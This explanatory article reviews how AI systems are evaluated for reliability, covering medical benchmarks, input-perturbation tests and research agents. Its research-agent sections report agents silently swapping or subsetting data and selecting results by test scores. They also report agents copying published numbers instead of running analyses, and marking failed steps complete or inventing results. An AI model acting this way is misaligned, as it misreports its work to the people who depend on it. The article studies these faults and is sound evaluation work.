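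Worst-of-k scoring also prevents good runs from cancelling bad ones. It takes the lowest score from k runs of each case and averages these lowest scores over all cases. OpenAI uses a measure of this kind in HealthBench, a benchmark that grades answers in healthcare conversations against criteria written by doctors. Worst-of-k scoring suits answers with graded scores. If five answers to one question score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, their mean is 0.74, but their worst-of-five score is 0.2. For pass-or-fail results, worst-of-k is the same as pass^k.

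Worst-of-two scoring would lower the share of acceptable answers to the respiratory questions from 88% to about 85% for ChatGPT-5.5, from 81% to 76% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and from 74% to 65% for Grok 4.1. Grok 4.1, which scored lowest on a single run, would lose the most. Because the score can only fall as k, the number of runs per case, rises, a worst-of-two score isn't comparable with a worst-of-sixteen score. Grading mistakes can also lower the score, since one unduly harsh grade is enough to set the result for a case.

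### Orders that change while the verdict stays the same

An agent in a hospital's record system does more than write answers. It orders tests, drugs and referrals, and a pass-or-fail score can miss changes in these orders. Bellibatlu and colleagues looked for such changes in MedAgentBench, a simulated record system with data from real, de-identified patients. They chose 50 tasks that could call for an order or a new entry in the record, such as a blood-pressure reading. Two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, did every task five times at a temperature of 0.05 and five times at 0.7, for 1,000 runs in all. The researchers then compared the orders themselves, including the address on the record server to which the agent sent each one. (They counted new entries as orders too.)

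At the higher temperature, Llama placed an order in at least one run on 43 of the tasks, and on all 43 the orders differed between runs. On 26 tasks it placed an order in some runs but not in others. On 28 the clinical content differed between runs, such as a code, a recorded value or a dose. One task required it to record a blood pressure of 118/77. One run put both numbers under the code for systolic pressure, another put 118 under the code for diastolic pressure, and a third put 77 under the diastolic code.

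The benchmark's verdict often stayed the same when a model's orders differed between runs. On 22 of Llama's 43 tasks, all five runs received the same verdict despite different orders. Qwen's orders differed on 10 of the 20 tasks where it placed any, and the verdict didn't change on any of them. Both models were more consistent at the lower temperature, where orders differed on 11 of 21 tasks for Llama and 3 of 20 for Qwen.

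The number of tasks that vary at least once can only grow as researchers add runs, so Bellibatlu and colleagues also report pairwise disagreement, which teams using a different number of runs can compare with their own results. Two runs of the same task produced different orders 8% of the time for Qwen at the lower temperature and 29% at the higher one. For Llama, the figures were 33% and 78%.

Missing orders were hard to notice. In the 26 tasks where Llama placed an order in some runs but not others, 72 runs ended without an order, and the agent declared the task finished in 61 of them. Not all of these omissions were mistakes, because some tasks call for an order only if a laboratory value is low or out of date.

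Other orders went to the wrong address. The researchers sent an identical order to the right and wrong addresses on a real copy of the record server, which created the order at the right address and rejected it at the wrong one. MedAgentBench never passes orders on to its server and reports success for anything in a readable format, so the agent received no error that would prompt it to try again.

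Across both models and temperatures, the orders changed but the verdict did not on 38 tasks. In 36 of them, the agent failed all five times. In the other two, it passed every time, and the orders differed only in the label beside an identical procedure code. The study therefore contains no case of an agent that always passed while changing what it ordered. However, the verdicts did not show that the agents failed in different ways. Those differences matter to whoever has to fix the failures, since a referral that the agent never placed and one that the server rejected have different causes.

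The experiment shows that such changes exist and that a benchmark can miss them, but not how often they occur in clinical agents in general. The models were small and heavily compressed to run on a single consumer graphics card, and the tasks were the first ten in each of five groups. The agents also had to write out their own requests to the server, which caused many of the errors. A later version of MedAgentBench provides ready-made tools for this, and GPT-4.1 reached 91% success with them. The level of compression also changed the kind of failure. With a less compressed Qwen, the same ten tasks still produced varying orders, but none were misdirected and more were missing. Bellibatlu and colleagues accept that a leading commercial model might show none of these problems. Their method would work on such a model too, and it requires only the logs that a benchmark already keeps.

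### Steady answers that are wrong

Chatrath and colleagues scored their repeated runs for correctness as well as agreement, so their data can show how often a system is consistently wrong. The last column below is derived from the two before it.

| System | Mean accuracy over three runs | Right in all three | Same verdict in all three | Same wrong verdict in all three | Share of unanimous verdicts that were wrong |
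|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.7% | 64.2% | 79.7% | 15.5% | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.8% | 63.5% | 77.0% | 13.5% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 60.8% | 76.4% | 15.5% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.3% | 59.5% | 78.4% | 18.9% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.6% | 48.0% | 68.9% | 20.9% | 30% |

A hospital would get somewhat more accurate verdicts by running each case three times and trusting only unanimous ones than by running each case once. Between 18% and 30% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with 27% to 39% of single runs. But staff would have to decide the 20% to 31% of cases on which the runs disagreed. Agreement is therefore some evidence that a verdict is right, but far too little to act on without a check.

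Depending on the system, between 48% and 64% of the wrong runs came from cases that got the same wrong verdict all three times. These figures support a weaker version of Chatrath and colleagues' conclusion that the systems' errors are mostly stable rather than random. The other wrong runs came from cases where at least one run disagreed, so a rerun has some chance of exposing the error. Every system was least dependable on cases where the right response was to say that the record could not settle the question. The subset contains an unusually large share of these cases, so the percentages would probably be better on the full benchmark.

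The prescription study has a plainer example. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller version of ChatGPT, found only 45% of the 270 problems, the lowest share of the five chatbots, but its ICC of 0.94 was among the highest. Kimi found the most problems, 70%, and had an almost identical ICC of 0.95. A hospital choosing between the two on repeatability alone would have had no reason to prefer Kimi.

Xiao and colleagues likewise counted a pair of answers as clinically consistent even if both gave the same unsafe advice. In their first round, ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 4 of the 50 emergencies, and Grok 4.1 did so in 11. Repeating such an answer in the second round raises a model's consistency score.

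The reference answers used to identify these steady errors can also be wrong. Three AI systems produced most of the reference verdicts in CliniCARE-Bench by majority vote, and clinicians who reviewed a sample agreed with 64 of 70. Some of the "same wrong verdicts" in the table may therefore be correct, and running the cases more times would not show which ones.

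## Experiments that alter the input

A perturbation test changes a case in a controlled way. It can sometimes expose an error that a system makes every time, which rerunning the same case can't do. This is possible because a system that reaches the right answer for a bad reason tends to go wrong once that reason is gone. Perturbation tests come in two forms.

An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the output. For example, adding two typing errors to a message doesn't change the illness it describes, so the advice should stay the same. Rabanser and colleagues' robustness score for general-purpose agents includes a test of this kind, with reworded prompts. A sensitivity test makes a change that should lead to a different output. If a researcher raises the potassium in a blood result from a normal 4.1 to a dangerous 7.1, a system that still recommends a routine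 appointment has not used the value.

Neither invariance tests nor sensitivity tests are enough alone. A system that recommends a routine appointment for every patient passes every invariance test, and one that answers at random passes many sensitivity tests.

### Patients' messages in a different style

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether the way patients write changes the advice they get. The team used 61 questions from cancer patients, attached to summaries written by GPT-4, and 147 health questions from Reddit. Because they planned to change the patients' gender, they had already removed from both sets every case in which gender matters medically, such as ovarian or prostate cancer.

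The researchers then made nine altered copies of each message. For five of them, they used simple text rules to put everything in capitals or in lower case, or to add typing errors, extra spaces or exclamation marks. For the other four, they used a small language model, Llama-3-8B, to swap or remove the patient's gender, or to make the tone uncertain or "colourful" (dramatic). According to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, the alterations imitate particular groups of patients. Extra spaces and typing errors represent people with limited English or little experience of computers, and uncertain language represents people with health anxiety.

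An invariance test is valid only if the alteration does not change the medical content. The team preserved details such as medication and earlier diagnoses, checked the model-written copies by hand, and measured the length and emotional tone of every version. The colourful copies of the cancer questions were about 15% longer than the originals, so the extra length may explain a little of their effect.

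GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a specialised medical model, each answered every version three times. Llama-3-8B then reduced each answer to three yes-or-no decisions: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should come in for a visit, and whether they should receive a resource such as a laboratory test.

Models change some of their answers between runs even when the input stays the same, so a raw count of changes would overstate the effect of an alteration. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore ran the original messages again and used the changes between those runs as a baseline. If 10% of decisions change when the message is unaltered and 17% change when it is in capitals, the capitals account for seven percentage points.

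Measured this way, the alterations changed an extra 7.3% of decisions about managing at home. Colourful language had the largest effect (12.9 points) and capitals the smallest (5.4). The changes also tended to go in a harmful direction. Switches from advising care to advising the patient to manage at home rose by about 4.5 points, and switches that clinicians' answers showed to be wrong rose by about 4. MIT News describes the result as a 7 to 9% increase in advice to self-manage, but in the paper that range covers changes in both directions.

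After researchers added extra spaces to the input, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. Women were more likely than men to be wrongly advised to stay at home. Overall accuracy did not change, presumably because other errors became rarer as these became more common.

In a second experiment, on 1,333 exam and dermatology cases, each of seven alterations made the models' diagnoses about seven points less accurate. Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that conversation makes the problem worse. Their figures give this little support, because accuracy fell by 7.6 points in a conversation and by 7.5 when the model received the whole case at once. Oddly, capitals, typing errors and a swapped gender also all reduced accuracy by about the same amount. Something common to all the altered runs may have contributed.

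These models are now old. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) covers GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. Emotional wording lowered GPT-5's score from 6.53 to 3.98 on the study's own scale, the largest fall of the four. In 5 of 40 cases that introduced a contradiction, GPT-5 alone abandoned a judgement that had been correct. But when asked which problem was more urgent, all four models changed only about 5% of their judgements. The study isn't a repeat of the MIT experiment and scores its models differently, but it suggests that tone still affected at least one much stronger model, while basic judgements of urgency stayed fairly stable.

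### Exam questions without their usual clues

An exam can also lead to shortcut learning, in which a system learns a clue that happens to accompany the right answer rather than the medical facts that make it right. For example, a model might diagnose pneumonia from the question's mention of fever and a productive cough, without using the chest X-ray.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models rely on shortcuts in MedQA, a benchmark of licensing-exam questions. They replaced the correct option in 100 questions with "None of the other answers". The patient and the right treatment stay the same, but the treatment is no longer listed, so a model answering from medical knowledge should choose the new option. A clinician checked every altered question and confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. Without this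 check, the researchers might have counted defensible answers to the other 32 as mistakes.

All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84%, o3-mini from 96% to 79%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 81% to 43%. The other three lost between 26 and 37 percentage points.

Some of this drop probably reflects harder questions rather than shortcuts. To choose "none of the other answers", a test-taker has to reject every other option, which is harder than recognising the best one, and doctors might find it harder too. Bedi and colleagues had no human participants, so they can't separate the two effects. Comparing models partly avoids this problem, because they all faced the same extra difficulty. One model matched DeepSeek-R1's 93% on the original questions but fell to 59% on the altered ones. With only 68 questions, the estimates are rough, and the 95% interval for DeepSeek-R1's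 loss runs from 3 to 19 percentage points.

The two models whose scores fell least, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were the only ones built to reason at length before answering. Most leading models now do this, so the weakness may have shrunk. Testing them on the same 68 questions would show whether it has.

Many medical questions come with a scan or photograph, which researchers can also remove to test a model. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran a series of such tests at Microsoft on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Clinicians helped them identify 175 NEJM questions that nobody should be able to answer without the image. For 40 questions, the team replaced the image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct.

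| Accuracy | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAMA, with images | 86.6% | 84.8% | 84.8% | 69.9% |
| JAMA, images removed | 82.9% | 74.9% | 82.7% | 68.9% |
| NEJM, with images | 80.9% | 80.0% | 80.9% | 66.9% |
| NEJM, images removed | 67.6% | 65.0% | 67.0% | 37.3% |
| 175 image-dependent questions, with images | 66.3% | 67.4% | 61.7% | 46.3% |
| The same 175, images removed | 37.7% | 37.1% | 37.7% | 3.4% |
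| 40 questions, original image | 83.3% | 80.8% | 76.7% | 36.7% |
| The same 40, image swapped | 51.7% | 47.5% | 52.5% | 41.7% |

A high JAMA score is evidently poor evidence that a model can read medical images, since most models lose little without them.

On the 175 image-dependent questions, the best response to a missing image is to say that the question can't be answered without it. GPT-4o often refused to answer, so it got the lowest score in the table. The other models guessed, partly because the prompt told them to reply only with an option. Random guesses would be right 20% of the time, but theirs were right about 37% of the time. Gu and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised some questions from the web or had learned which answers are common.

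The wrong options also seem to have helped GPT-5 answer without the image. When the team replaced all four with unrelated options from other questions, its accuracy without the image fell to exactly 20%. With the image, the same replacement raised its accuracy to 91%, because the unrelated options were easy to rule out.

Gu and colleagues also say models change their answers after trivial alterations, such as reordering the options, but their figures for this are less dramatic. After reordering, GPT-5 got ten fewer of the 175 questions right without the image and eight more with it. Changes of this size could be random, and the totals don't show how many individual answers changed.

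Swapping the images lowered most models' scores by 24 to 34 points. GPT-5 got 83% of the original questions right. If it had ignored the images and repeated its answers, it could have scored no more than 17% after the swap. It scored 52%, so it responded to many of the new images. Gu and colleagues accept that some of these may have been harder to read than the originals.

Newer models also did better than older ones under these tests, though the gains were modest. Models released since then may have improved further. However, the clues are in the questions, so any model trained on similar exams can learn them, and a rising score on the unaltered questions doesn't show whether it has.

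### False advice planted in discharge notes

A tool that summarises records depends on the records being right. In a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Omar, Klang and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York measured how readily models accept a false statement in a record. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* describes how doctors inserted one piece of false advice, such as drinking a glass of cold milk every day to soothe the oesophagus, into each of a set of real discharge letters. The team also collected health myths from Reddit and wrote fictional cases. They then gave more than 3.4 million prompts to 20 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3 and Gemma.

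The models accepted 46.1% of the false statements in the discharge letters and 8.9% of those from Reddit. The Straits Times' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* gives an overall rate of about 32%. The rate for the letters is more striking because the basic prompt asked the models to look for medically incorrect information.

Klang's interpretation is that the wording of a claim affects the models' responses more than its correctness does. The gap between the letters and Reddit is weak evidence for this, because the two sets contained different claims. Myths that circulate on Reddit may be easier to recognise than advice a doctor has made up to sound plausible.

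A second part of the experiment is more convincing because it kept each claim the same and changed only the argument around it. Models accepted a claim more often when the prompt added that a senior clinician had confirmed it or that ignoring it could have serious consequences. Adding that many people supported the claim lowered acceptance by almost 20 percentage points on average. A model that based its answers only on the medical content would have passed this invariance test by giving the same answer to every version of a claim.

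GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false statements overall, while some small models, such as Gemma-3-4b-it, accepted more than 60%. A medical model called MediPhi accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything. A system that rejected every statement would also score zero, so a low acceptance rate means little without knowing how often the system rejects true statements.

Larger models generally accepted fewer false statements, and today's leading models are much stronger than GPT-4o, so 46% isn't a sensible estimate for a current product. But the test may be easier than real use, because a doctor who asks for a summary doesn't usually ask the system to look for errors. A summary that repeats the advice about cold milk is faithful to its source, so it would pass a check for unsupported claims. A hospital that wants its software to look for errors in the record has to ask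 for that separately and test for it.

### Proteins whose binding sites no longer fit

In drug research, physics can supply the expected answer for a sensitivity test. Chemists want to know where a small molecule, called a ligand, will attach to a protein. Co-folding models, of which AlphaFold3 is the best known, predict the protein's shape and the ligand's position together. On a standard benchmark, AlphaFold3 places about 81% of ligands within 2 ångströms (roughly the width of an atom) of their true position, compared with 38% for the best earlier method.

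A ligand stays in its binding site because the surrounding amino acids attract it and leave room for it. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) removed these conditions and checked whether the models' predictions changed. They began with CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They altered the protein in three ways, each time replacing all 11 amino acids whose side chains come within 3.5 ångströms of the ATP. The first version used glycine, which has almost no side chain and so can't hold the ligand in the usual way. The second used phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the space. The third replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and polarity.

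Masters and colleagues then tested their own expectation that the ATP should leave. They ran physics-based simulations in which the ATP could move in and out of the site, and measured how much of the time it was bound. It was bound 61% of the time in the unaltered protein, and never with phenylalanine or dissimilar amino acids. With glycine, it was still bound 42% of the time, because it kept some contacts with the protein's backbone and nothing blocked its way in. A model that leaves the ATP in the glycine version is therefore not clearly wrong.

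All four co-folding models left the ATP at its usual site. In the phenylalanine version, RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 kept the ATP entirely inside the site, which no longer had room for it. AlphaFold3 and Boltz-1 shifted it but still favoured that site. With dissimilar amino acids, the models again put the ATP in its usual place, and in several predictions atoms overlapped in physically impossible ways.

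CDK2 was in the models' training data, so they might have memorised it. The team therefore repeated the test on MEK1, a protein absent from that data. Three of the four models placed its ligand correctly before the protein was altered, and all three kept it in almost the same position after every alteration.

The team also altered 285 other complexes and gave them to AlphaFold3. With every alteration, more than half of the ligands that it had originally placed correctly stayed where they were. Even among predictions with a confidence score above 80, between 42% and 52% kept the ligand in its original position, compared with 78% for the unaltered proteins. The published simulation results don't include these 285 complexes, so it is less certain that each of their ligands should leave.

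Masters and colleagues have a plausible explanation. Most co-folding models look up related proteins and use them as a guide. Changing 11 amino acids out of a few hundred barely affects which relatives the search finds, so the model still receives mostly the same information.

The models did respond to some chemical changes. In another test, Masters and colleagues added methyl groups one at a time to glucose, which weakens its binding to a protein that normally holds it. AlphaFold3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom gradually moved the glucose out of its pocket. Chai-1 removed it after the first methyl group, which they count as the expected response. But in their simulations, glucose with one methyl group was still bound 81% of the time, so Chai-1's response may have been too strong.

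*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* points to the same weakness in real complexes, without artificial mutations. The methods' accuracy depended strongly on how closely a complex resembled the training data, however the researchers defined success. A chemist working on an unfamiliar protein should therefore expect less than the headline 81%. Masters and colleagues recommend checking important predictions with physical simulations or experiments.

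### Whether artificial changes matter in practice

Critics can fairly object that a system may fail on unrealistic altered inputs and still do well on the ones it will receive in practice. Few patients write a whole message in capitals, for example, and no drug project begins with a protein whose binding site consists of phenylalanine.

An AI system can prove more useful in practice than tests suggest, as happened in drug discovery. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* reports that, in early studies of known complexes, protein structures from AlphaFold2, the predecessor of AlphaFold3, seemed less suitable for placing ligands than experimental structures. When researchers used both kinds of structure to search for new ligands, they found about as many with each, and the ligands were of similar quality. The early studies didn't alter any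 inputs, but studies that do may also underestimate how useful a system is in practice.

A perturbation test can show what a system relies on without showing how often this will cause harm. Extreme alterations are suited to showing what a system relies on because the right response is easy to agree on. To estimate the harm, a clinic would also need to know how common the alteration is. Suppose a clinic handles 1,000 messages a day, one in ten is colourfully written, and the 6.5-point rise in switches to self-care that Gourabathina and colleagues found for such messages applies. The clinic would then see six or seven extra switches a day. If only one message in a thousand were written that way, it would see about one every two weeks.

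Researchers can also make the alterations more realistic. Gourabathina and colleagues based theirs on studies of how patients communicate, but a language model wrote some of them, and the team plans to use variations written by people. Some changes that seem artificial also happen in practice. For example, images can fail to upload, and doctors make mistakes in discharge letters.

Giving the altered cases to people tests whether the alteration removed information or made the case harder. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares the treatment decisions of clinicians and models on cases with changes of gender, style and format. Some of the format changes may hide or play down clinical details, so a changed decision on those cases isn't necessarily an error. Marzyeh Ghassemi, the MIT study's senior author, told MIT News that follow-up work had found models "fragile to changes that human clinicians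 are not". If that holds up, lost information can't be the main reason for the models' errors, because the clinicians worked from the same messages.

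## Tests of AI systems on long scientific tasks

In perturbation tests, researchers compare the short answers a system gives to closely matched questions. A research agent, by contrast, may work for hours or days and deliver a report, code and figures, and often nobody knows in advance what the right result is. Researchers therefore have to compare its work with a study that people have already done, or ask experts to check it piece by piece.

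### How a research agent works through a study

Research agents split a goal into smaller tasks, search for information, write and run software, inspect the results and change their plans, as King (2026) explains in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*. Many systems divide this work among several agents. One is Edison Scientific's Kosmos, which Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Kosmos*. A scientist gives it a research goal and a dataset. It then runs up to ten literature searches and data analyses at a time, adds summaries of the results to a shared record, and uses that record to choose the next tasks. After up to 12 hours, it writes three or four reports.

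An agent can make an error at any stage of a long task. Suppose a scientist gives an agent ten years of hospital records and asks whether a diabetes drug slows memory loss. While reading, the agent cites a paper as evidence that the drug works, although the paper found a benefit only in mice. A reader who checks only that the paper exists will miss the error. When planning, the agent counts a visit to a memory clinic as memory loss, which misses patients with memory loss whose doctors never referred them. Only someone who knows how the hospital makes referrals is likely to notice.

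The coding stage can go wrong without any error message. If two tables store patient numbers in different formats, merging them may drop a third of the patients, and the program will still finish. In the analysis, the agent might try four ways of adjusting for age and report only the one with the clearest effect. When it writes up the study, it may turn an association into a causal claim such as "the drug slows memory loss", and readers would have to check the study's design to see that the evidence doesn't establish a cause. As with the 20-step tasks described earlier, one such error can spoil the result.

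### Reproducing published results

Research is easiest to check when someone already knows the answer. In computational reproduction, an agent receives the code and data behind a published paper, and has to get the code running and report a particular result. *CORE-Bench* (2024) introduced a benchmark for this, and the best agent at the time solved 60% of the tasks at the easiest level.

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, corrected errors in the benchmark and tested newer agents at the hardest level, where an agent has to work out for itself how to run the code. The best agent solved all 39 tasks, and the next four each solved 38. Two agents also solved all of another 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics. A perfect score on 39 tasks is still compatible with a failure rate as high as about 9%.

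Results depended heavily on the software framework around the model. With the same reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks in one framework and 51.3% in another. A laboratory therefore can't infer an agent's reliability just from which model it uses.

When Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents repeatedly, no agent's stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than guessing would. The agents' confidence averaged 32%, although 93% of the runs succeeded. An agent's confidence tended to fall as it encountered more error messages, but the number of error messages was unrelated to whether the final answer was right.

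The team also measured whether an agent saves people time. Five researchers attempted results from 20 papers in 50 sessions, half of them randomly assigned to use an agent. Sessions without an agent took about 2.1 times as long, and five of them reached the three-hour limit, which no agent session did. In 19 of the 25 agent sessions, the agent did all the work after a person started it. All five researchers co-authored the study. The team had no verified answers to compare the results with, so the experiment measured speed but not correctness.

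In bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data by computer, the most favourable results come from Anthropic, which developed both the models and the benchmark. Anthropic reports in *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* that its current models match human experts on real datasets, and that the latest ones solved many problems that a panel of experts could not. Gulluoglu, Baby and colleagues (2026) note in *Practical Use of Advanced AI Frameworks on Real-Life Scientific Problems* that independent evaluations of research agents keep finding gaps between developers' claims and what the systems can do.

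Reproducing a finding is harder without the original code. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) took 16 recent papers about the inner workings of AI models and gave three AI systems only the claim each paper had tested. The systems had to design and run their own experiments. Three human experts then scored all 48 attempts on their use of data, experimental design, execution and analysis.

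Mechanist, the system the paper is named after, scored between 83% and 92% on the four criteria. That was roughly 9% to 13% higher than Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, and 31% to 38% higher than AI Scientist, a system built for automated research. The scores measure the quality of the work, not the share of claims that a system reproduced correctly. Two LLM judges also ranked Mechanist first, but by smaller margins. Wang and colleagues also built Mechanist, supplied it with 32 methods from the field they were testing, and chose the papers.

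AI Scientist scored low because it often spent its fixed budget dealing with missing software and unfamiliar file layouts, then finished with a minimal program instead of a full reproduction. Such a program runs without errors, so someone who checks it only briefly could mistake it for a finished experiment.

### Questions with no published answer

Most research questions don't come with a known result. To test agents on such questions, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave them the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the findings. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the agents' results as if reviewing them for the conference.

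One question was whether researchers can measure and control an LLM's personality traits by changing its internal weights. The other was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables of data starts doing worse because the data have changed. Hospitals that use predictive risk models face the same problem.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, separate funds for computing, and full access to the web. Both agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults on rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments, and a person had to fix only one software bug. Nine of the 11 team collaborators who answered had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

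The papers were much weaker. The original authors gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They found the agents' early ideas reasonable and similar to their own first attempts, but the agents abandoned those ideas after small, unconvincing tests. The agent working on the detector discarded six approaches in the first 14 hours and never changed direction after that, though it had more than 100 hours left. The agent working on personality traits had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

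Each agent also had an AI reviewer, which rejected every draft and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they didn't redesign the experiments.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have affected the study's design. The agents could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed them towards weak papers.

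The failures do not seem specific to one model. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. It found a better dataset, but again ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. It spent its whole model budget in just over two days. Pilot runs with Opus 4.8 had failed in similar ways, so running an agent again would probably not have produced a good paper. Newer models may do better, and the team plans to test some of them. Both questions were about AI, so the results may not apply to laboratory sciences.

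### Checking a report one statement at a time

A scientist can't tell from an overall grade which parts of a report to trust. Mitchener and colleagues extracted 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and asked expert scientists to classify each as supported or refuted. The experts could not see the code or papers that Kosmos cited, so they had to repeat the analysis or search the literature themselves. The number of statements of each type can be calculated from the published percentages.

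| Type of statement | Statements checked | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 55 | 85.5% |
| Finding from the literature | 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 79.4% |

On average, about seven of the 34 statements checked in each report were wrong, and nothing distinguished them from the correct ones. The interpretations were the least accurate, and scientists are most likely to act on these because they explain what the results mean. Only 19 interpretations were checked, so their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

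Mitchener and colleagues work for or with Edison Scientific, and they chose the three reports as representative. Their audit gives every statement equal weight, so a wrong sample size counts as much as a wrong conclusion. Some refuted statements may not be clear mistakes, because two competent analysts can get different results from the same data. The breakdown by statement type is still more useful than a single accuracy figure, because it shows readers which statements to check most carefully.

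### How the work goes wrong

Some systems replace the data they were supposed to use. In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) invented a task to test two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The systems had to develop a method for working out the hidden rule that sorts sequences of coloured shapes into two groups. Because the task was new, the systems could not rely on results from their training data.

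Both systems often used only part of the supplied data, or generated new data, without saying so in the final paper. In several cases, the resulting accuracy was higher than the best result the researchers had given the systems for comparison. A reader would take that as a success on the original data.

Methods can change in the same way. In the Mechanist test, one experiment required a particular technique for steering a model's behaviour, but Claude Code used a different one. Although both are established, an experiment with the second doesn't test a claim about the first.

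Other systems make choices that favour the result they are looking for. Machine-learning researchers usually set aside some data for a final test and choose their method without looking at those data. Otherwise they may pick a method that did well on the test by luck. Luo and colleagues checked whether the two research systems followed this rule. They gave each system sets of five candidate results to choose from, then reversed the order of the final-test scores and changed nothing else. A system that ignored the test scores would have kept making the same choices.

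The share of trials in which Agent Laboratory chose the candidate with the best training and validation results fell from 78.5% to 43.5%. The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst candidate nearly half the time. In both systems, the component that selects results receives the test scores, so developers could remove this fault by withholding them.

The AI Scientist v2 also tended to choose easier datasets when it could see the best previous score on each. Without those scores, it chose evenly across levels of difficulty. Kirgis and colleagues, however, found that their agents began with attractive claims but dropped them when the evidence went the other way. The two systems that Luo and colleagues tested are older and directly reward good test results.

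An honest analysis can still lead to a claim that is too strong. The detector agent tried six hand-designed measures of signals inside the prediction model, found that none helped, and concluded that no internal signal would. Its AI reviewer pointed out that six failures did not establish that, but the claim stayed in the paper. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called the inference "a huge leap".

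Kosmos made a subtler error with data on the brain chemistry of cooled mice. It correctly reproduced the original scientists' main finding, that cooling changes how the brain handles the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Kosmos then tried to rule out that the brain was making more of these building blocks from scratch. But the data showed only how much of each substance was present, not how fast the brain was producing it. Mitchener and colleagues accept that the data could not settle the question.

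Agents also report failed steps as complete. In one CORE-Bench run, the links to the data pointed to a folder that didn't exist. The agent, running on GPT-5.4, searched the web for the paper's published results instead of repairing the links, and submitted a number from a different experimental condition. The benchmark marked the answer wrong, but the agent could have received full marks without running the analysis if it had copied the right number. Nadgir and colleagues had already corrected or removed 20 tasks in the original benchmark that allowed shortcuts.

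A second check can catch invented or misreported results. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiments, agents working under a main agent made such errors at least five times. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five. A false report of a result is easier to correct than a poor choice of experiment, because the main agent can compare the report with the files.

Many of these failures can't be seen in the finished paper. Luo and colleagues asked an LLM to decide whether examples of automated research contained particular faults. It was right 53.7% of the time when it had only the paper and 81.5% of the time when it also had the code and the records of each step. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The researchers had planted some of the faults and told the LLM what to look for, so it would probably do worse on faults nobody had anticipated.

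Experts can learn only a limited amount from reading AI-written papers. For *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026), ten experts rated five AI-written papers on detecting diabetic eye disease, mixed with 15 papers by people, without knowing which were which. Experts can judge whether such papers seem clear and original, but they can't tell from reading them whether the system had, for example, replaced half of the eye images during the research.

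### The dispute over A-Lab's materials

A self-driving laboratory adds robots to the cycle. It chooses and runs physical experiments, analyses the measurements and uses the results to choose the next experiments. King argues that science suits AI partly because the physical world, though it may be hard to understand, doesn't try to deceive anyone. Experiments might therefore seem to guard against software errors.

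A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, tested that idea on inorganic materials. Computer models had predicted compounds that should be stable. Robots mixed and heated powders to make them, and software identified the products from the way they scattered X-rays. In *Nature* in November 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted.

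Leeman and colleagues, a group of chemists, examined each product and concluded in *PRX Energy* in 2024 that none was a new material. They judged the automated analysis of the X-ray patterns unreliable. They also found that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials. The predictions had assigned each element its own positions in the crystal, but in the known materials some elements share positions at random.

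The chemists objected mainly to how the products were identified, not to how the robots handled the powders. The X-ray measurements were real, but the software that interpreted them searched for the compounds that the models had predicted. A physical experiment can correct an AI system only if a person or an independent method interprets the result correctly.

### What it costs to check

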